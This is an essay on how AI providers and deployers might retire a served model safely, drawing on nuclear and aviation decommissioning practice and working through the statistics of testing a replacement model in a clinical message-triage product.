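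A new holder of a model would need more than its weights. EASA explains that in aviation, approvals for changes and repairs pass to the new holder along with the type certificate. The equivalent for a model might include the software that runs it, later fixes, misuse filters, test results and a list of known flaws. The old provider would have to hand these over, and the new one would have to show that it could use them.

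**Funding.** Owners of nuclear plants set money aside for dismantling because it is expensive and happens after the plant has stopped earning. Shutting down a model is cheap by comparison, so a provider doesn't need a fund for it. But if the provider goes bankrupt, someone still has to serve the model for the rest of its notice period and keep the weights secure. A small reserve outside the company's control could pay for both.

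**Staged relaxation.** The planned American nuclear rules reduce an owner's duties as the fuel cools and leaves the site. A model's weights stay the same, so the passage of time alone is not a reason to relax anything. But the number of people who could be harmed falls as the provider restricts access. The provider could work through these stages:

1. No new customers.
2. Access only for registered safety users and researchers.
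3. No outside access, with the model ready for a quick restart.
4. Weights in offline storage.
5. All copies deleted.

Customer support and monitoring for misuse could end at stage 3. Security would have to continue until stage 5.

**Records.** The duty to keep records applies to both provider and deployer with little change, because experienced staff leave software companies just as they leave old plants. The deployer should record what it uses the model for, which version it uses and how it tested that version. The provider should keep each retirement notice as customers received it.

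Providers' public pages are not reliable enough for this purpose. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compiled retirement dates from several companies and found that Google's page no longer listed models retired before November 2025, including the Gemini 1.5 family.

Records also matter after an accident. TR 5469 notes that explanations of an AI system's decisions can help investigators if someone has recorded the input. Suppose a caller's family complains a year after the helpline's model was retired. The helpline may still have the caller's message, but only a provider that has kept the weights can run the same model on it again.

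The final radiation survey at a nuclear site stops the owner from abandoning the site too early. A model's retirement date shows when the service stops, but people may still be at risk after that. A better test of whether the withdrawal is finished would be that every registered safety user has either validated a replacement or no longer needs the function. The provider could also check for failed requests to the old model, which come from products that nobody has updated, but a product that calls the model only in emergencies might not send one for months.

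| Duty | Does it apply to a served model? | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | In changed form, split between companies | Provider and deployer |
| Checking neighbours | In changed form, including shared capacity and backups | Provider, host and deployer |
| List of known operators | In changed form, as a register of declared safety uses | Provider and host, with deployers' help |
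| Authorisation | Yes | Provider for the date, deployer for the new model |
| Protection during the change | Yes, if the model performs a safety function | Deployer, with an overlap from the provider or host |
| Revalidation | Yes, if safety depends on the product | Deployer |
| Transfer to a new holder | Rarely, mainly after a bankruptcy | Old and new providers |
| Funding | Not for dismantling; a small reserve may help | Provider |
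| Staged relaxation | In changed form, based on access instead of decay | Provider |
| Records | Yes | Provider and deployer |
| A test for being finished | In changed form | Provider, with confirmation from deployers |

### What to do with the weights

Stored weights let a provider reverse a retirement that turns out to be harmful, and this can be much quicker than restarting a nuclear plant. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying ChatGPT users within five days, while the Palisades restart has taken more than four years. But OpenAI was still serving GPT-4o through its API at the time. A restart will take longer if the provider has reassigned the computers and stopped maintaining the software that ran the model. It would therefore make sense to keep a model ready to run for at least a few weeks after retirement, when unexpected problems are most likely to appear.

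The same weights also remain a hazard after the service has ended, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the provider's filters or monitoring. The radiotherapy source in Goiânia was likewise still dangerous after the clinic had stopped using it. Unlike the caesium in that source, which decayed slowly, weights don't decay at all. A thief can also copy them without removing the original, whereas anyone who visited the clinic building could have seen that the source was missing.

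An old model may become less of a security concern as better ones are released, since a criminal would have little reason to steal a model worse than those freely available. That depends on what the model can do and what has been released since, so the provider should check both before relaxing security.

Anthropic has committed to keeping its models' weights, but a separate safety policy covers how it will protect them. Preserving the weights conflicts with protecting them from theft. Keeping several copies online makes a restart quick but gives a thief more opportunities, while one encrypted copy in a vault is harder to steal but easier to lose. Providers could keep a model ready to run at first, then move its weights offline once the users and systems that depend on it have switched to another model.

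Deleting every copy would end the hazard from theft, but then no one could restart the model, study it later or rerun it for an accident investigation. If models have interests that matter morally, which Anthropic treats as a possibility, deletion might also harm the model. Deletion may still be the right choice if a model could seriously help someone build a weapon and the provider can't protect its weights adequately.

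A developer can't withdraw weights it has released to the public. It can delete its own copy and stop supporting the model, but other people can keep running theirs. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer whose weights have been released or leaked cannot decommission what others build with them. The developer therefore has to consider the end of the model's life before release, much as a nuclear owner plans decommissioning before the plant opens.

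This permanence also benefits deployers. A helpline that runs a released model on its own computers can choose when to stop using it, and no provider can cut off its access. But the helpline has to find and fix any faults itself, like the American owner of an old light aircraft whose maker has closed.

### Objections to giving providers these duties

A provider could object that a general-purpose model has no safety function to analyse. TR 5469 partly supports this objection. It warns that a vague specification makes it hard even to define a tolerable level of safety, because the definition of the safety function depends on the specification. A provider can't calculate how often a model fails at a task unless someone has described the task.

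An AI model has no safety function until someone gives it one, just as a valve in a warehouse has none until someone installs it. The deployer can write the specification. For example, the helpline's product must mark urgent messages within 30 seconds and miss no more than one in a hundred. Providers shouldn't have to certify a model for every use, but they should still ask which customers have given it a safety function.

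The objection is harder to answer for people who use a chat app directly. Someone may ask the app every week whether a symptom needs a doctor, and nobody has written a specification for that use. The app's provider is also its deployer, so it has to consider common uses like this itself.

Providers also can't know every use of their models. Customers may keep their purposes confidential, resellers may stand between the provider and the final product, and reading private conversations to find out who depends on a model would itself be harmful. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) says it is unclear how to carry out one proposed kind of risk assessment for general models, such as GPT-3 and Bard, because they have so many applications.

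This limits what a provider should have to do, but EASA's expectations cover only known operators. A provider can ask its customers to register, and it can give generous notice to allow for unregistered uses. It will still miss some dependents, particularly those who don't realise they have a safety function. The helpline's manager, for example, might think of the model as a tool for tidying the queue.

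A third objection is that terms of service can make the deployer responsible for how it uses a model. This objection has considerable merit, because the deployer chose to rely on the model, knows what could go wrong and can add a fallback. If the provider were responsible for everything, it might ban safety uses, and some deployers would continue them without telling the provider.

A contract can't give a deployer control over the retirement date or let it run a model whose weights it doesn't have. Aviation divides duties more sensibly, with airlines maintaining their aircraft and the certificate holder looking after the design, because each has information and powers that the other lacks. By the same principle, the deployer should be responsible for its product, and the provider should give notice of the retirement, keep the old model available alongside its successor for a time, and compare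 the two.

The most serious objection to long support is that it keeps weaker models in use. An old model may make more mistakes and be easier to misuse. It also takes up computing capacity, and a deployer given a year's notice may not start preparing until the last month.

Delay is worthwhile if the risk of a hurried switch outweighs the risk of keeping the old model longer. Suppose the helpline receives 1,000 urgent messages a month. The old model misses 2% of them and the new one misses 1%, so each month of delay means ten more missed messages. If a hurried switch left messages unsorted for three days, about 100 urgent ones would go unmarked, which would cancel out ten months of benefit from switching early. But if the helpline could complete its tests in six weeks, waiting a year would only add missed messages.

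Providers could therefore limit longer support to registered safety users who have a dated plan to switch, and charge them for the extra capacity. If the old model turned out to be dangerous in other uses, they could cut off everyone else first.

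## A worked retirement of a served model

Suppose a software company sells a product that reads patients' messages and flags the urgent ones for a nurse. One customer, a hospital, receives 100 urgent messages a day, and another, a clinic, receives one. The product relies on a served model, which its provider proposes to retire in 60 days. Both customers require the replacement to miss no more than 2% of urgent messages.

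The procedure below roughly follows the order of the functional safety standards. It adds two practices that software companies already use: running the old and new systems side by side, and briefly switching off the old one to see what breaks.

| Step | Who is responsible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | A named manager at the provider | The reason, the proposed date and every name that customers use for the model |
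| 2. Search for dependents | Provider, cloud host and software company | Usage records, a search of the product's code, replies from declared safety users |
| 3. Impact analysis | Provider for the differences between models; software company, hospital and clinic for the effect on patients | A written account of what happens if a flag is missing, late or wrong |
| 4. Choice of replacement | Software company | Test results for each candidate and for the old model |
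| 5. Parallel running | Software company, with nurses at each site | Both models' answers, the nurses' judgements and a count of misses |
| 6. Short planned outages | Provider | A list of failed requests and who sent them |
| 7. Decision | A senior manager at the provider for the date; hospital and clinic for the replacement | Signed decisions that compare the results with limits set at step 3 |
| 8. Switch-off | Provider | A failed test request for every name and region |
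| 9. Period for restoring the model | Provider | A tested way to restart it and a log of late requests |
| 10. Record | Provider and software company | All of the above, with the reasons for each decision |

### Finding who depends on the model

Google reports in a guide to retiring its internal software that such projects are unlikely to make meaningful progress without explicit owners. Google also uses tools that discourage or block new uses of a system while a team is removing it. A model provider could similarly close the old model to new customers as soon as it announces the retirement.

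The provider's usage records will identify the software company, but probably not the clinic. Klein and Klein (2024) warn in *Hunting for Risky Dependencies* that indirect dependencies get harder to understand as a system grows, and that services meant for internal use often turn out to serve outside users. The provider therefore has to ask the software company who its customers are and what they use the flags for.

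The software company also has to search its own code. *When the Model Retires* found that 94% of the open-source applications that moved away from a retired model had the model's name written directly into their source code, and 26% had to change it in three or more files. The search should cover every version of the name. When Anthropic retires Claude Opus 4.5, for example, its dated and undated names will both stop working.

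Sending an email does not establish that a customer knows about the retirement. The email goes to the account that created the API key, and that account may belong to a contractor. Several developers in the study learned of a retirement when a request failed.

The impact analysis then covers the effects of a missed flag. A miss delays care by a few hours if the clinic's nurse reads every message by the end of the day, but it could kill someone if nobody opens unflagged messages until after the weekend. In England this analysis would probably come under NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*, a standard for organisations that use health IT. The standard is under review, and a consultation on it closed on 11 September 2026.

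### Choosing a replacement

In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how their company replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a customer service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They started with eleven models that had passed checks for things like privacy and cost. They dropped two that could not reliably produce the required output format, compared the rest with the old model, and then dropped another for being too slow. They chose two replacements because their main choice could not process files.

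Because the automatic graders made mistakes, the researchers had people mark a small sample of answers by hand. They used this sample to estimate each grader's error rates and included that uncertainty in every comparison. Even the best grader accepted an estimated 37.5% of wrong answers on the company's own test set. Doctors should therefore label the test cases for urgent medical messages.

The software company should also check when the replacement will be retired. Anthropic recommends Claude Haiku 4.5 to customers who used its two previous Haiku models, but the earliest retirement date for Haiku 4.5, 15 October 2026, has already passed. A customer who moves to it could get another retirement notice at any time.

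### Parallel running

In parallel running, the software company sends each message to both models but acts only on the old model's answer. Engineers call the copied messages shadow traffic. Pan (2026), in *The Model Deprecation Notice That Landed During Your Code Freeze*, lists parallel running among the steps for revalidating a product, along with rebuilding the test set and getting sign-off. In Pan's example, a team gets 90 days' notice during a freeze on code changes and has less than 30 days left for these steps when the freeze ends.

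The test should compare flags, since the wording will differ. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) points out that a model never gives exactly the same answer twice, even to the same prompt, so checking for identical text would raise constant false alarms.

If a nurse reads only the messages on which the two models disagree, the nurse will not find urgent messages that both models miss. Someone also has to read at least a random sample of the messages that both label routine. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors found a hazard in 165 of 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. If the same share of messages were urgent here, the clinic would receive about 12 messages a day in total and the hospital about 1,200. At two minutes each, reading them all would take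 40 hours a day at the hospital but 24 minutes at the clinic, so the clinic can read everything.

The 2% limit is hard to meet. Basu and colleagues tested several models and combinations of tools, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Two set-ups met the researchers' target for use with a clinician checking flagged messages. The more sensitive one still missed about 6% of hazards, and it flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages. Newer models may do better, but the software company can't assume they will.

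### How many urgent messages the test needs

Suppose the replacement misses a share p of urgent messages, and each miss is independent of the others. It catches one message with probability 1 − p, and it catches n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 2% or more, the chance of a run with no misses is at most 0.98^n. For 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that such a replacement would pass no more than 5% of the time:

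0.98^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 = 148.3.

The test therefore needs 149 urgent messages without a miss. This number depends on the miss rate, not the size of the site, so the hospital receives enough messages in two days, while the clinic takes 149 days.

If the test allows one miss, that miss could be any of the n messages, which adds a second term:

0.98^n + n × 0.02 × 0.98^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 236.

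The first formula also gives the highest miss rate that is still consistent with a clean run. After 60 days without a miss, the clinic has

p < 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049,

so it can show only that the replacement misses fewer than 4.9% of urgent messages. At 4.9%, the clinic would miss about 18 urgent messages a year, compared with about 7 at the 2% limit.

A rule used in surgery gives a quick check on these figures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons who have seen no case of a complication in n patients to take 3/n as the highest likely risk. For 60 messages, that gives 5%.

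A short test can also reject a good replacement. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, four times better than required, the chance of passing the test with no misses is 0.995^149, or only 47%. A longer test that allows a few misses is fairer:

| Urgent messages | Misses allowed | Chance that a replacement with a 0.5% miss rate passes | Time at the hospital | Time at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 47% | 2 days | 149 days |
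| 236 | 1 | 67% | 3 days | 236 days |
| 456 | 4 | 92% | 5 days | 456 days |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 149 messages and extend the test to 236 after seeing one miss, a replacement that misses 2% will pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

IEC 61508 has an annex that applies the same kind of reasoning to software with a record of past use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, warn that engineers often use such formulas when the conditions don't hold. The cases must be independent, the failure rate must be constant, the testers must detect every failure, and future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the test inputs. Patients' messages will never quite satisfy the last condition, so 149 cases is a minimum. The hospital should spread its test over several weeks, because messages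 from two weekdays in July are weak evidence about weekends or the flu season. Running 30 messages five times each would not meet the minimum, since that gives 150 results but only 30 different cases.

If doctors wrongly labelled 1% of the test messages as urgent, even a perfect replacement would pass the no-miss test only 22% of the time. In the Medicaid study, three doctors labelled each message, and they agreed well but not perfectly. A second doctor should review the labels before anyone sees the replacement's answers.

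### What the clinic can do

The clinic can't collect 149 new urgent messages in 60 days, but it has several ways around this.

It could replay stored messages. Five months of records should contain about 150 urgent ones, and the replacement can process them in minutes. But if the only record of urgency is the old model's flag, the test leaves out every urgent message that the old model missed. To find those, a doctor would have to read all of the roughly 1,800 messages, including the routine ones. If engineers adjust the product's instructions until the replacement passes, they must not count the same messages as evidence.

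The clinic can count stored and new messages together if they are similar enough. With 60 new cases, it would need only 89 stored ones, provided the replacement missed none in either group.

Pooling sites is faster still, as ten similar clinics would collect 149 urgent messages in 15 days. But the pooled rate can hide one bad site. If the replacement missed 1% of urgent messages at nine clinics and 10% at the tenth, the pooled rate would be 1.9%, within the limit. The tenth clinic's rate might be higher because its patients write differently. Basu and colleagues found colloquial language in 59% of real messages but in only 20% of scenarios written by doctors, and they caution against assuming that safety results carry over from one population to another.

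Temporary human review protects patients while the evidence builds up. The clinic switches to the replacement on day 60, and a nurse reads every message until the count reaches 149. The nurse's readings also supply the labels for the test. People miss things too, especially if they see the model's answer first, so the nurse should judge each message before looking at the flag. This takes little nursing time at the clinic. The hospital would need about five nurses, but only for its much shorter test.

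The provider could also give declared safety users longer notice, though this helps only if the clinic starts testing early. *When the Model Retires* estimates that 82% of migrations in its sample came after the old model had shut down. The figure was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI interface with a year's notice. Migrating from that interface required developers to rewrite code, which may also have made them plan earlier.

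The best combination for this clinic is probably to replay stored messages and then have a nurse read everything for a few months. This doesn't require other clinics to be similar or the provider to agree to a delay.

### Planned outages

A search will not find everything that depends on the model. Before removing an old internal system, Google's engineers announce planned outages and make them longer as the removal date approaches. The outages often reveal dependencies that nobody knew about.

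Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* describes a cruder version. Engineers did not always know who owned a server, so they switched off relatively inactive ones and waited for complaints. They found that about 15% of all machines were unused. Microsoft has since moved to an inventory with clear owners, which is the better method when an outage could hurt someone.

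Atlassian planned to gradually remove an old type of password from its code-hosting service, Bitbucket, in 2026. According to its *Deprecation notice*, the passwords would stop working four times a day for seven weeks. Each outage would last 15 minutes in the first week and five hours in the last, or 20 hours a day. One customer fixed a problem after the first outage and ran into it again nine days later. Another timed tests to coincide with several later outages and noticed no interruption. A provider should therefore check that its planned outages happen.

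Even this schedule could miss a rare user. The outages total 441 hours over 49 days. A product that sends a request about once a month, at random times, would have only a 46% chance of failing during one of them.

Outages can also do more damage than the company expects. GitHub (2018) planned to switch off an old service for a week, but decided this would be too disruptive and replaced it with a gradual series of outages. GitHub's *Paused* (2022) reports that the company postponed another removal after seeing how a single 12-hour outage affected users.

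An AI provider could first add a warning to each of the old model's responses, as *When the Model Retires* suggests, so that the warning appears in the running product as well as in someone's inbox. It could then refuse requests from everyone except declared safety users for a few minutes at a time, with staff ready to end the outage early. Safety users who haven't declared themselves would still be at risk, which is a good reason to keep the first outages very short.

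### Decision, switch-off and restoration

Suppose that by day 60 the hospital's replacement has passed, the clinic has seen no misses in its 60 new cases, and the outages have revealed two forgotten products, neither of which affects safety. The clinic has agreed to have a nurse read every message, so the senior manager can approve the retirement for everyone rather than have the provider keep the old model running for the clinic until day 149.

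At switch-off, the provider sends a test request to every region under every name the model has had. Each request should return an error, not an answer from another model.

The provider then keeps the old model ready to restart for declared safety users. It should have practised the restart beforehand, since Knight Capital's staff made their problem worse by reversing a change in a hurry. One month is probably too short a time to keep the model ready. Among the post-shutdown migrations in *When the Model Retires*, only 27% happened within a month and 55% within three months. A product that averages one request a month has a 63% chance of sending at least one in the first month and a 95% chance within three months.

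The record should include the old model's answers to the test messages. Once the model is off, the software company can't produce them again, and it will want them for comparison when it next has to change models.

### Signs that a retirement is going wrong

Some problems show up only after the switch, and a few are easy to mistake for success:

- **A different model is answering.** The software company should log the model name in each response, but the name may not settle the matter. *When the Model Retires* cites research in which clients often could not verify which model they were using, though the pattern of answers to trivial questions could identify it.
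- **Requests for the old model continue after the deadline.** The provider should trace the sender of each one before it closes the period for restoring the model.
- **The flags stop.** At one urgent message a day on average, the clinic has less than a 1% chance of receiving none for five days.
- **The answer is always the same.** In one application that the study examined, a tool for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model had gone. About 8% of the migrations that the coders confirmed involved a silent failure of some kind. The clinic could send itself an invented message about chest pain every morning and check that the flag appears.
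- **The tests measure only average quality.** The replacement may have a better overall score and still do worse on the messages that matter most.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured that last problem by putting 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on a test of following instructions rose by 1.9 percentage points, but on 8.3% of the questions the chance of a correct answer fell by at least 20 points. If those questions had been messages about strokes, the clinic would have been worse off with the newer model despite its higher average score. The software company should therefore report misses separately for each kind of emergency, although each kind then needs its own 149 cases to meet the same standard.

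Xu and Wu also found that the move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the instruction-following score by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points under marking that allowed small differences in format. A nurse reading the answers might see no change, but software that looks for the exact word "URGENT" could miss a message that the model had classified correctly. The final test therefore has to cover the whole product, up to the flag on the nurse's screen.
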